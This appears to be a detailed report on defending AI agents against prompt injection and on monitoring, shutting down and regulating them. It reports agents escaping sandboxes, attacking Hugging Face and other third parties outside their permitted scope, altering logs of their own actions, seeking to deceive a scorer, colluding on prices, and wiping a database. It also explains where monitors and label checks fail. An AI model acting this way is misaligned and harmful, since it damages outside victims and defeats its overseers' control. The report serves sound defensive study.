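Costa and colleagues tested FIDES in 2025, mainly with GPT-4o. Once they excluded cases the benchmark had misjudged, they counted 152 successful attacks against an undefended agent and none against FIDES. When FIDES hid data but made no checks, 21 attacks succeeded.

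The share of tasks completed without an attack shows what this protection cost:

| Setting | No defence | Label checks only | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Hiding data in variables recovered some of the lost tasks in every category except travel, where the policy allowed many actions even after the agent had read untrusted text. There, the variables mostly gave GPT-4o more opportunities to make mistakes. With o1, a stronger reasoning model of the time, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks.

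According to Tallam and Miller's *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), CaMeL's developers reported that it completed 67% of AgentDojo tasks. In a later test in *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks (30%). SecureClaw completed 59 and let four attacks through. SecureClaw's developers had to adapt CaMeL's code for the comparison, which may have lowered CaMeL's score, but both tests show a substantial loss of usefulness.

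Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that such comparisons are unfair to the defended agents. Undefended agents in benchmarks act without asking anyone, whereas many real products ask a person to approve consequential actions. A fairer test would also count the approvals each agent needs. Even basic label checks cut approvals by up to a third without reducing the number of tasks completed.

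### Successors in 2026

Newer systems extend these methods to settings that the originals did not cover, such as hand-overs between agents. If the support assistant copies part of a customer's email into its message to the billing agent, the copied text loses its untrusted label, and the billing agent treats the whole message as an instruction from its user. This can happen even if CaMeL protects each agent separately.

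*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this failure and proposes a remedy called multi-CaMeL. It gives agents one channel for trusted instructions and another for data that the receiving agent's planner can't read. The interpreter blocks anything derived from a tool's result from entering the instruction channel. Averaged over five models, attacks in a multi-agent version of AgentDojo succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with separately protected agents and 0% with multi-CaMeL. One of the models, GPT-5.5, resisted every attack without any defence, so the benchmark's attacks may now be too weak to test the best models.

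Stronger models also lost less performance under the restrictions. On a separate benchmark of professional tasks, protecting each agent with CaMeL reduced task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Adding the second channel reduced task completion for those two by less than one further point.

Operators can also inspect a CaMeL program before the agent acts. CaMeL's own policies apply to one tool call at a time, but *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds software that checks every path through the program. It can enforce a rule that the agent must eventually close any ticket it opens, which a monitor that can only stop the agent could not do. If a program breaks the rule, the planning model gets an example of the failure and tries again. The software simplifies loops, so it sometimes rejects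 a safe program.

Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect because they normally look at the screen before every action. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write responses in advance to everything it expected to appear. The plans contained about 40 branches on average, compared with four for AgentDojo tasks. The agent kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker could not add actions, but could still influence which branch the agent took by misleading the model that reads the screen.

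Coding agents pose another problem because it is hard to predict what a command will do. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) runs each command in a sandbox and records which files it opens and which sites it contacts. It checks file changes before applying them and network requests before sending them. It also stores labels with the files, so notes that an agent saves from the web on Monday are still labelled untrusted when it reads them during a payroll session on Friday.

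### Simpler rules

Many developers can't rebuild their agents around an interpreter, but they can limit what an agent combines. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) allows an agent at most two of these properties in one session:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change things or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties must be supervised, for example by a person who approves its actions. The rule resembles Willison's three conditions for a leak, but its third property is broader, so the rule also covers a planted instruction to delete files.

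In one of Meta's examples, a travel assistant reads the web and can access the user's private details, so a person has to confirm every booking. In another, a research assistant browses freely but has no access to private data. An agent's properties can also change during a session; for instance, it can lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

The rule is easy to apply, but it addresses only the worst effects of prompt injection. The Mythos 5 agent that targeted developers on GitHub during AISI's tests would probably have satisfied the rule because it had no sensitive data to begin with. Meta warns that the rule does not cover an agent's own mistakes, and that a user may approve a dangerous action without reading the warning.

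Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from a stricter principle. Once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action. They describe six designs that follow this principle to varying degrees:

| Design | How it works | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | The agent can do only what is on the list |
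| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading untrusted data | The data can still change what an email says |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | A document can falsify the answer about itself |
| Dual LLM | One model plans, and another reads untrusted text without tools | The reading model can return false information |
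| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, as in CaMeL | The data can still change what an email says |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | It stops only some attacks, those in the prompt |

A company could use the action selector for a support chatbot that only links customers to their latest order or the password page. The selector would not work for the support assistant, which has to read a customer's record before writing a reply.

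### A different kind of claim

Testers have defeated many filter-based defences by adapting their attacks to them. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a filter that stopped every fixed attack on one model let through 8.2% of adaptive attacks.

A filter's success rate covers only the attacks that somebody has tried, whereas the refusal to send Ben's contract follows from the rules. No wording in the stranger's email will get the contract sent to the new address unless the email has the wrong label, some way of sending data skips the checks or the code has a bug.

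Kim and colleagues tested this kind of claim by assuming that an attacker controlled everything the model wrote once a planted instruction reached it. The results therefore did not depend on how readily the model followed planted instructions. All 51 attacks succeeded in a permissive sandbox, and three of 39 succeeded in one based on Claude Code's settings. Flowsh stopped all 40 attacks against it. The test covered only 19 attack scenarios.

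### What the guarantee leaves out

According to Kolluri and colleagues, the guarantee holds when data are "appropriately labeled" and the policies are correct. Labelling is easier for researchers, who can know in advance where the attacks will be. Costa and colleagues, for example, labelled a field untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. A company has to decide without that knowledge whether to trust a supplier's invoice or a shared document that visitors can edit.

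A reasonable label can also be wrong. Kim and colleagues treated data from software package repositories as trusted in their tests. Mythos 5's malicious package was on PyPI, one such repository, so an agent relying on that label would have had no warning about it. CaMeL and FIDES also trust the user's message, although users sometimes paste in text that somebody else wrote.

Policies take work to write and maintain. CaMeL's developers give this as one reason why "prompt injection attacks are not fully solved". Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, is "deeply nervous" about any system that requires ordinary users to think about security policies.

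Even with correct labels and policies, an agent can give a wrong answer. A planted instruction could make the quarantined model return an empty summary of Ben's email, and FIDES would deliver it to him because its checks control where the summary goes but don't test its accuracy.

The checks also allow misuse that stays within the policy. When Replit's agent emptied Jason Lemkin's database, no outsider had influenced the agent, so the command would probably have passed a trust check. Stopping an agent that ignores its instructions while using only trusted data requires some other control, such as narrower permissions.

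Information can also leak indirectly. If an agent's actions depend on a secret, someone who observes them may learn something about the secret, even if the agent never sends it. FIDES does not prevent this because, according to Costa and colleagues, doing so would make the system too restrictive to be practical. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) offers a stronger formal guarantee that accounts for such leaks.

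### Tasks that depend on untrusted text

Ben may want the agent to act on what an email says, such as by completing a to-do list from a colleague. The planner then has to read the list to know which tools to use. In AgentDojo, over 40% of banking and Slack tasks depend on the data in this way. Many of the banking tasks that FIDES failed required it to follow instructions in a file, which the policy was meant to prevent.

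*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that an agent may legitimately need to follow outside documentation, for example to use an unfamiliar API. A digital signature from the API's maker could justify trusting those instructions for that purpose. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes a less restrictive form of the Dual LLM design that lets a model keep using tools after reading untrusted text, but only in ways the labels allow.

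Prudentia, the agent that Kolluri and colleagues built on FIDES, can ask the user to vouch for a piece of text. If the user vouches for an email with ten tasks in it, the agent can carry them all out without asking for ten approvals. Prudentia also has access to the labels and policies, so it can take them into account when planning. It needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than FIDES on AgentDojo. But if the user vouches for an email without reading it carefully, the agent will also treat any instruction planted in it as trusted.

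These systems can also be slow. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, finds that the extra processing makes existing methods less practical for agents that must respond quickly. It calls for simpler tracking and for principled ways to relax a label when that is safe.

The Flowsh tests show that the difficulty now lies in tasks that combine untrusted and confidential data. Working without approvals, an agent running on GPT-6.2 Sol completed only six of 27 runs of such office tasks, compared with all 24 runs of tasks that didn't combine the two.

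When a person could approve blocked actions, it completed 21 of those 27 tasks, with about 2.5 requests per completed task. But the person was simulated and always made the right decision, which most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts did not.

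## Monitoring sequences of actions and stopping agents in time

Labels and approvals help when an agent reaches a limit set in advance. Replit's agent had the permission it needed to empty Jason Lemkin's database, so it met no such limit. In cases like this, the operator has to notice what the agent is doing and stop it before it finishes.

### What a monitor can watch

A working agent leaves several kinds of record:

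| Record | What it shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls and results | What the agent did, and in what order | Why the agent did it |
| Network traffic | Which addresses a machine contacted and how much data moved | Encrypted contents |
| Credential use | Which key opened which service, and when | Which agent used a shared key |
| Written reasoning | The agent's stated plans and doubts | Plans the agent never wrote down |
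| Messages between agents | Requests, offers and division of work | Messages left where nobody thought to look |

In the July incidents, several of the important alarms came from network and credential records. OpenAI's alert of June 27 came from a security tool that detected agents scanning the research network, and unusual requests involving identities and access rights triggered its alert of July 19. Data leaving through Tor triggered AISI's alert. Staff could tell from these alerts that something odd was happening, but not what the agents were trying to achieve.

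An agent's written reasoning can directly reveal that it may be acting outside its permitted scope. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one agent wrote during the attack on Hugging Face, "We're attacking third-party HF using leaked token, potentially outside intended scope." Chain-of-thought monitoring is the automatic review of such text for signs of unwanted behaviour. It works best alongside a record of the agent's actions, because the reasons an agent states may not be the real reasons for what it does.

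A model's developer can also inspect its activations, the internal numbers it computes as it runs, and train a small classifier to recognise patterns in them that tend to accompany unwanted behaviour. A company that uses the model through an API usually cannot see these activations.

### Review before a tool call

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a mode called auto-review. When the agent proposes a tool call that needs elevated permissions, a second model reviews the call before it runs. The system then either blocks the call or asks the user to confirm it.

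Reviewing calls before they run can prevent harm entirely, but only for calls that reach the reviewer. Auto-review might not have examined the calls that saved files to create the first message board, because they might not have needed elevated permissions.

OpenAI ran auto-review on transcripts from the Hugging Face incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one. OpenAI was testing its own product, and it calls the experiments preliminary. Its report doesn't say how many transcripts it tested or how often auto-review flagged harmless calls. A replay also can't show what the agents would have done after being blocked, and live agents sometimes look for a way around a block.

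For longer tasks, OpenAI built a monitor that checks the whole trace as it develops for signs that the agent is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can resume the work after a false alarm. Such a monitor could catch a breach of the payroll rule, but some steps may already have done damage by the time a pattern appears.

### From record to shutdown

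OpenAI's plan after the incident shows how an alert can lead to a shutdown. The process, which the company set out in its technical report and in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), has five stages:

1. Activation classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token it produces.
2. If they detect a possible problem, automated investigators with more computing power examine the tool calls, the available reasoning and the full sequence of activity. They look for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.
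3. The system notifies security and research staff, with a goal of doing so within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. For the most severe alerts, it pages them at any hour.
4. The paged staff have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.
5. Staff end the run. OpenAI is also developing tools to halt whole classes of runs across the company, selected by workload, type of agent or type of evaluation.

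By October, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) listed four automated layers that come before the human response: activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation.

Under the new rule in the fourth stage, doubt about a severe alert leads to a pause. In June, the on-call staff were unsure and let the evaluation continue. Much still depends on how the system ranks the alert, since it might not rank a few notes about missing files as severe enough for the rule to apply.

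The two 30-minute periods total an hour, not counting the time before the monitor detects a problem. A response within that time would have been quick enough to interrupt much of the Hugging Face attack, which lasted about two days. But Cloudflare's attackers exported its support cases in just over three minutes, and an agent that makes two requests a second can make 7,200 in an hour. Fast, irreversible actions therefore need a check before they run.

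OpenAI is working on a way to end evaluations automatically if the paged staff don't respond within a short time. Its eventual goal is fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems.

Ending a run doesn't undo everything the agents have set up. In the first hours of July 20, OpenAI's staff had to disable 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By July 23, the company reported that it had shut down all work involving the research model's family. It later found another version still running and shut that down on July 29. A tool for halting a whole class of agents can miss any that aren't on the operator's list of what is running.

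OpenAI also says it will specify which teams must respond to an incident, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. It is adding sensors to individual machines, decoys that should attract only unauthorised activity, and regular tests of whether its alarms work.

### The claim of a day's warning

Before the incident, OpenAI monitored the reasoning of most of its internal coding agents and many of its training runs, but those monitors did not run on the evaluations in which the attack began. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For its Astra models, the requirement covers all use with tools. The company aims to monitor every workload that connects a model to tools.

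OpenAI says its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The timeline makes this plausible. On July 9, two agents separately took full control of the virtual machines that contained their sandboxes, and one of them then bypassed the network controls. The agents first extracted internal data from Hugging Face early on July 11, so an alert at either step would have given more than a day's warning.

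This is another retrospective test by OpenAI. While studying old transcripts, the company had improved its monitor specifically to find the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident, so the monitor may do less well on a new kind. The claim also doesn't cover how many false pages staff would have received over the same period, or whether they would have acted on the real one.

Simulated attacks and audits of current activity would be better tests. OpenAI's October account lists both, along with red-teaming. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) describes monitoring as one of three ways to assess a model, alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits.

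### AISI's move to real-time monitoring

In AISI's case, detection took far longer than the response. The agents' unsanctioned actions began on July 25, but the alert came only on the morning of July 28. Staff then stopped the runs within an hour. If the actions had been detected on the first day, staff could have stopped the runs almost three days earlier.

AISI is therefore introducing real-time monitoring that can flag or block actions outside an evaluation's scope. It is also building finer network controls into its cyber tests. AISI says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented harm, and only narrowly. A less careful maintainer might have accepted the malicious code before anyone at AISI saw the alert.

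AISI runs these tests to find out what models can do, but if a monitor blocks a legitimate step in real time, the agent may fail the exercise and appear less capable than it is. A monitor that only flags actions avoids this, but someone then has to respond quickly.

### False alarms when harm is rare

Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms if harmful actions are rare. Suppose a company's agents take 1,000,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. The monitor flags 99% of the harmful actions, but also 1% of the harmless ones:

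- True alerts: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9
- False alerts: 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

The monitor's precision is the share of its alerts that are true:

9.9 / (9.9 + 10,000) ≈ 0.001, or 0.1%

Staff would get about 10 true alerts among 10,000. Checking them all at five minutes each would take more than 830 hours. Detecting every harmful action would hardly change the precision, but reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would raise it to about 9%, with about 100 false alerts left.

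In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters argues that chain-of-thought monitoring offers little practical protection, because a monitor that can detect misbehaviour in one trace may not raise useful alerts across millions. The distinction is sound, but it doesn't support the whole conclusion, because harmful actions aren't always rare. If 10,000 of a million actions were harmful, a monitor that catches 99% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones would raise 9,900 true alerts and 9,900 false ones, a precision of 50%. Hundreds of agents attacking together are therefore much easier to notice than one agent misusing a key.

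Grouping alerts by trace can also help, depending on the rule. Suppose the million actions came from 10,000 traces of 100 actions each, and the 10 harmful ones were split evenly between two traces:

| When staff get an alert | Approximate alerts | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|
| For every flagged action | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| For every trace with at least one flag | 6,340 | 0.03% |
| For every trace with at least five flags | 36 | 5% |

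Reporting every trace that has at least one flag helps little, because a harmless trace of 100 actions has a 63% chance of being flagged at least once by mistake. Requiring five flags before reporting a trace removes nearly all the false reports and would still catch both harmful traces about 96% of the time.

These figures assume that false alarms occur independently. An agent testing its own company's defences might set off many false alarms in one trace, so more than 34 harmless traces could reach five flags. The five-flag rule would also miss an agent that deletes a database with a single command.

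Ranking alerts by severity puts the deletion at the top, even if the trace has few flags. Staff can then respond to urgent alerts immediately and review the rest later. However, ranking doesn't reduce the number of false alerts, and a harmful action may wait too long if it looks minor, like the first request on the message board, which was only for a missing file.

Decoys can produce much cleaner alerts. If no legitimate task needs a particular credential, almost any attempt to use it deserves attention.

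An automatic pause prevents further harm while staff investigate, but false alarms disrupt other people's work. If each of the 10,000 false alerts stopped an agent for half an hour, the company would lose 5,000 hours of agents' work. Pausing only for the most severe 1% of alerts would cut this to about 50 hours. People who repeatedly have to restart harmless work might also begin to dismiss alerts out of habit, as many do with permission prompts.

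### Connecting records across agents and companies

A monitor that reads each trace separately can miss a plan divided among many agents. To detect such a plan, the operator has to combine the agents' records, which is much easier if each agent has its own credential and every request includes its run ID. The different services also need synchronised clocks and compatible log formats.

Hugging Face had investigated the July attack as its victim, while OpenAI had the records of the agents that caused it. The companies connected their investigations four days after Hugging Face's public announcement, by matching identifiers. Both had found some of the same stolen credentials. According to OpenAI, Hugging Face had also found the network name of OpenAI's package service and the outside account the agents had used for storage. A regular channel for exchanging such details might have helped them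 make the connection sooner.

Software can also test whether agents behave more alike than chance would explain. Suppose 700 agents work independently, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of contacting a certain obscure website in a given hour. The chance that five or more contact it in the same hour is about 0.08%, so such an hour would be worth investigating. But if the software ran this test every hour on 10,000 such websites, it would raise about eight false alarms each time.

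There may also be a real correlation between agents' actions without any coordination, as when copies of one model with similar tasks all look for the same file. Investigators could compare these agents with similar ones that don't share a service. They could also run a simple test of mutual dependence by checking whether visits to a site began after one agent left a message naming it.

The measured results so far come from easier problems than finding an unknown group of colluding agents. For example, the raters in Nakamura and colleagues' study had a conversation to judge, and Wijk and colleagues traced posts on a known message board at OpenAI. Neither result shows how often a live monitor would find a few colluding agents among thousands.

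Companies can also learn from incidents that other companies' monitors have found. In September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a process for tracking, investigating and disclosing cases of misalignment, along with six reports from the previous six months. METR wants all AI companies to track such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR also wants independent researchers to lead or review those investigations, and to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

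### Costs and shared mistakes

A full trace contains whatever the agent has read, which may include customers' letters, salaries and passwords. A monitor that stores the trace creates another copy that someone could steal. SecurityBrief New Zealand questions whether organisations can preserve privacy and security controls around these logs. Combining logs from several companies would put more data at risk. Sharing only account names and network addresses reveals less, but may leave out the context needed to tell an attack from normal work.

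Monitoring also takes time and computing power. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models, though this varies widely between workloads. The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it expanded monitoring and strengthened its research environments. Smaller operators could save money by monitoring only agents with access to sensitive systems, but AISI's agents caused trouble with little more than an internet connection.

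As with filters for planted instructions, adding a second model helps only if it makes different mistakes. In the base-rate example, a second reviewer that kept 99% of true alerts and rejected 99% of false ones would reduce the false alerts from 10,000 to 100. If it flagged the same harmless actions as the first monitor, most of the 10,000 would remain. Any kind of harm that both models missed would trigger no alert. Operators can reduce the risk of shared mistakes by using models from different companies or generations, and by relying partly on simple rules about credentials and network traffic.

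Greenblatt, one of the independent investigators of the July attack, told Fortune (2026) that the AI analysis of the transcripts was "often missing key details" and sometimes wrong or overconfident. Fortune suggests that chain-of-thought monitoring may therefore not be very effective. However, the AI analysts had a harder job than a monitor does, because they had to work out what hundreds of agents had done and why, while a monitor only has to flag what deserves a closer look. A monitor could still let a disguised code change through if it misread the change, as one of the AI analysts did.

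Written reasoning may also become less useful for monitoring as models improve. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI researchers studied how well models can reason without writing and how far they can control what they write. Models that were better at predicting text before further training could do more without written reasoning, and some design changes had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase models' control over what they write. The researchers consider these measures imperfect, but they expect more capable models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

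*Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical commentary, finds chain-of-thought (CoT) monitoring substantially less effective for OpenAI's Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also quotes Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as saying that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing". If that continues, monitoring will have to rely more on what agents do and on the models' internal activity.

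How much a monitor misses is the hardest thing to measure. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure this in open-ended real-world use, although its monitor had found cases that people would probably have overlooked. A real operator might therefore not know the monitor's detection rate, which was given as 99% in the base-rate example. Anthropic's first search for break-ins, for example, missed one of the four incidents.

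## What official guidance and law require

Operators mostly decide for themselves which of these controls to use. As of December 2026, government guidance on agents and the industry's own standards are voluntary. The binding laws either apply mainly to the largest developers and to certain sensitive uses of AI, or predate such agents.

### Advice from governments and industry

The strictest advice comes from the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US. On May 1, they jointly released the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), according to CISA (2026). It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. An agent that checks stock levels would qualify, but the support assistant probably would not, because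 it reads customers' records and writes to people outside the company. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the advice in August, after an agent went beyond what its user had approved.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is still working out what to recommend. In the draft *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) propose a project to show how companies could identify agents, limit their access, link their actions to a user and track the data they use. They also ask for help with questions such as how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do.

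The draft drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The project was still soliciting comments in November, according to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence"), and the planned practice guide had not yet appeared.

*Back to the Future*, a NIST staff blog post, is more specific. It warns against the now common practice of giving agents a person's own password, and recommends short-lived credentials with narrow scopes. It also recommends tokens that work only if the caller proves it holds a matching secret key. The thieves who took Drift's tokens could not have used such tokens without also getting the keys.

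Singapore's framework is voluntary too, although organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. IMDA published the first version of its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) in January and has since replaced it with version 1.5. In the January version, IMDA asks companies to judge an agent partly by whether they could reverse its actions. For example, staff can cancel a meeting an agent has scheduled but can't take back an email it has sent to a customer.

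OWASP, a non-profit best known for its list of common web security flaws, published a similar list for agents in December 2025. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, give the risks in this order:

1. Agent goal hijack, such as the hidden instructions in EchoLeak
2. Tool misuse
3. Identity and privilege abuse
4. Supply chain vulnerabilities, such as a malicious connector
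5. Unexpected code execution
6. Memory and context poisoning
7. Insecure communication between agents
8. Cascading failures, in which one error spreads through several systems
9. Exploitation of people's trust in agents
10. Rogue agents, such as the Replit agent that emptied a database

OWASP says more than 100 experts and practitioners helped develop the list. Its announcement illustrates the risks with incidents but gives no figures for how often they occur, so the order is best read as expert judgement.

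The last entry, rogue agents, covers collusion. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* describes rogue agents as "compromised or malicious" agents that may collude or hijack workflows. That description doesn't fit the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face well, because nobody had compromised the agents involved and many of them were trying to help each other with assigned tasks.

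### Identity, access, approval and logging

The three governments' documents overlap a good deal, and most of OWASP's entries correspond to something in them:

| | NIST | Five Eyes | Singapore | Closest OWASP risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | Own identifier, linked to a user | Own cryptographic identity, listed in a trusted registry | Own identity, tied to a responsible person, department or supervising agent | Identity and privilege abuse (3) |
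| Limits on access | Short-lived, narrow credentials | Least privilege, checked at every request | Minimum tools and data, and never more than the user's own rights | Tool misuse (2) |
| Human approval | Used sparingly, to avoid fatigue | Before high-impact actions | At set checkpoints, with audits of the approvals | Exploitation of trust (9) |
| Logging | Records that link each action to an agent | Unified logs that agents can't alter | Priority for high-risk actions | No separate entry |

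Official guidance differs most on human approval. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want a person to approve any action where a mistake could have serious consequences, such as sending data out over the network. An agent that browses the web does this constantly. NIST warns that frequent approval requests train people to click "allow" without thinking, and Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts supports that concern. IMDA offers the most useful answer, which is to check regularly whether approvers still catch bad actions.

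The Five Eyes guidance also suggests that several agents could jointly approve moderate-risk actions. This would add little protection if the agents were copies of one model, since they might all make the same mistake.

Its advice on logs is stronger. It says that agents should not be able to write to logs, and that any request to delete one should require a person's approval. Tampering is a real risk, since some agents in the Hugging Face attack altered records of their own actions.

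### Who must report an incident

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to developers of frontier models, which are models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The EU's AI Act places a comparable duty on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models on the EU market.

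The AI Act has a separate reporting duty for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed the main rules for these systems until December 2, 2027 for uses in sensitive areas such as hiring, and until August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates.

| Law | Who reports | To whom | Deadline |
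|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Frontier developer | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
| SB 53, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Frontier developer | An appropriate authority, such as the police | 24 hours |
| AI Act, models with systemic risk | Provider of the model | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" |
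| AI Act, high-risk systems (postponed) | Provider of the system | National market surveillance authority | 15 days at most, 10 for a death, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models sets specific deadlines for reporting incidents "without undue delay". A provider that signs it commits to submitting an initial report within five days of learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach.

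The attack on Hugging Face may not have been a reportable incident under California's SB 53. The law covers loss of control over a model only if someone dies or is injured, and catastrophic harm only if there are more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such deception and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents looked for ways to deceive a scorer during a test of their hacking ability. That could fit the deception category, though OpenAI could dispute how much catastrophic risk it showed.

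It is also unclear whether the AI Act's duty applied, because most of the agents ran on an internal research model and the Act mainly covers models that a company has placed on the EU market. SB 53 addresses internal use more directly. It requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, by default every three months.

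Reporting deadlines that start when a company discovers an incident give it little reason to look for one, since a company that searches its records thoroughly will have more to report.

Most companies that use agents are not frontier developers, so these duties don't apply to them, but privacy law may. If the support assistant emailed a European customer's address to a stranger, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation would normally require the company to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours, unless the leak was unlikely to put anyone at risk.

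None of this guarantees that the victim finds out quickly. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, points out that in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, the company that caused the harm held the main evidence and reviewed it only after an outside event. The firm suggests asking model providers and testing companies for contracts that require them to give notice of incidents that spread from their systems. Such contracts would not protect companies with no connection to the test, such as the security firm whose scanner installed Mythos 5's malicious package.

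### Break-ins that nobody ordered

Someone who tells an agent to break into a company's computer systems, or plants an instruction that makes it do so, is using the agent as a tool and can be guilty under ordinary criminal law. Cases where an agent breaks in on its own are harder, because the agent is not a legal person and a court has to look at what the people and companies behind it intended or knew.

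The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization". OpenAI meant its agents to attack practice targets, and neither published investigation suggests that its staff wanted them to enter Hugging Face. A prosecutor could argue that letting the tests continue after the June alert amounted to intent. But the staff knew then about a message board and forbidden internet access, which is not the same as knowing that agents would attack another company. Parts of the statute require only recklessness about the damage, but they still require the access itself to be intentional.

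The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 is broader in one respect. It does not require intent to access a particular computer, so a tester who tells an agent to hack a simulated network might have the necessary intent even if the agent accesses a different computer. But the tester must also know that the access is unauthorised. AISI had authorised attacks only on its own simulated networks. According to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*, AISI called the agents' attacks on real people "unprompted" and had not told the agents what they were prohibited from doing online. Leaving out that instruction may have been careless, but carelessness does not meet the Act's knowledge requirement.

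An agent that misuses a valid credential may not violate the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer had used his own login to search a licence-plate database in return for money. The Supreme Court held that he had not broken the Act, because he was entitled to use that database, whatever his purpose. By the same reasoning, the support assistant would not exceed its authorised access if it used its own token to search customer records for a bad reason. Using an administrator's key that it found in a shared folder would be closer to a violation, if a court could find a person with the necessary intent.

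A user's permission may not make access lawful either. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a US appeals court held that a company broke the law by continuing to enter Facebook accounts after Facebook had told it to stop, even though the accounts' owners had agreed. In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity, making a similar complaint about its shopping agent. Both disputes concern access that a company deliberately built into its product, so intent is much easier to show than for the July break-ins.

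### Prices that no person agreed

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Competitors who independently charge similar prices do not violate it, even if each expects the others to follow. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that parallel conduct alone does not prove an agreement. The pricing agents that Fish and colleagues tested could not communicate, so their high prices would probably be lawful in the US if they arose the same way in a real market.

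The vending-machine agents, by contrast, proposed a minimum price by email and accepted it. If real businesses had deployed them, a court would have to decide whether the businesses themselves had agreed to anything. In contract law, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, allows two parties' software to form a contract even if no person knew about it. But the Act was written for buying and selling, and a court need not apply the same rule to a price-fixing conspiracy.

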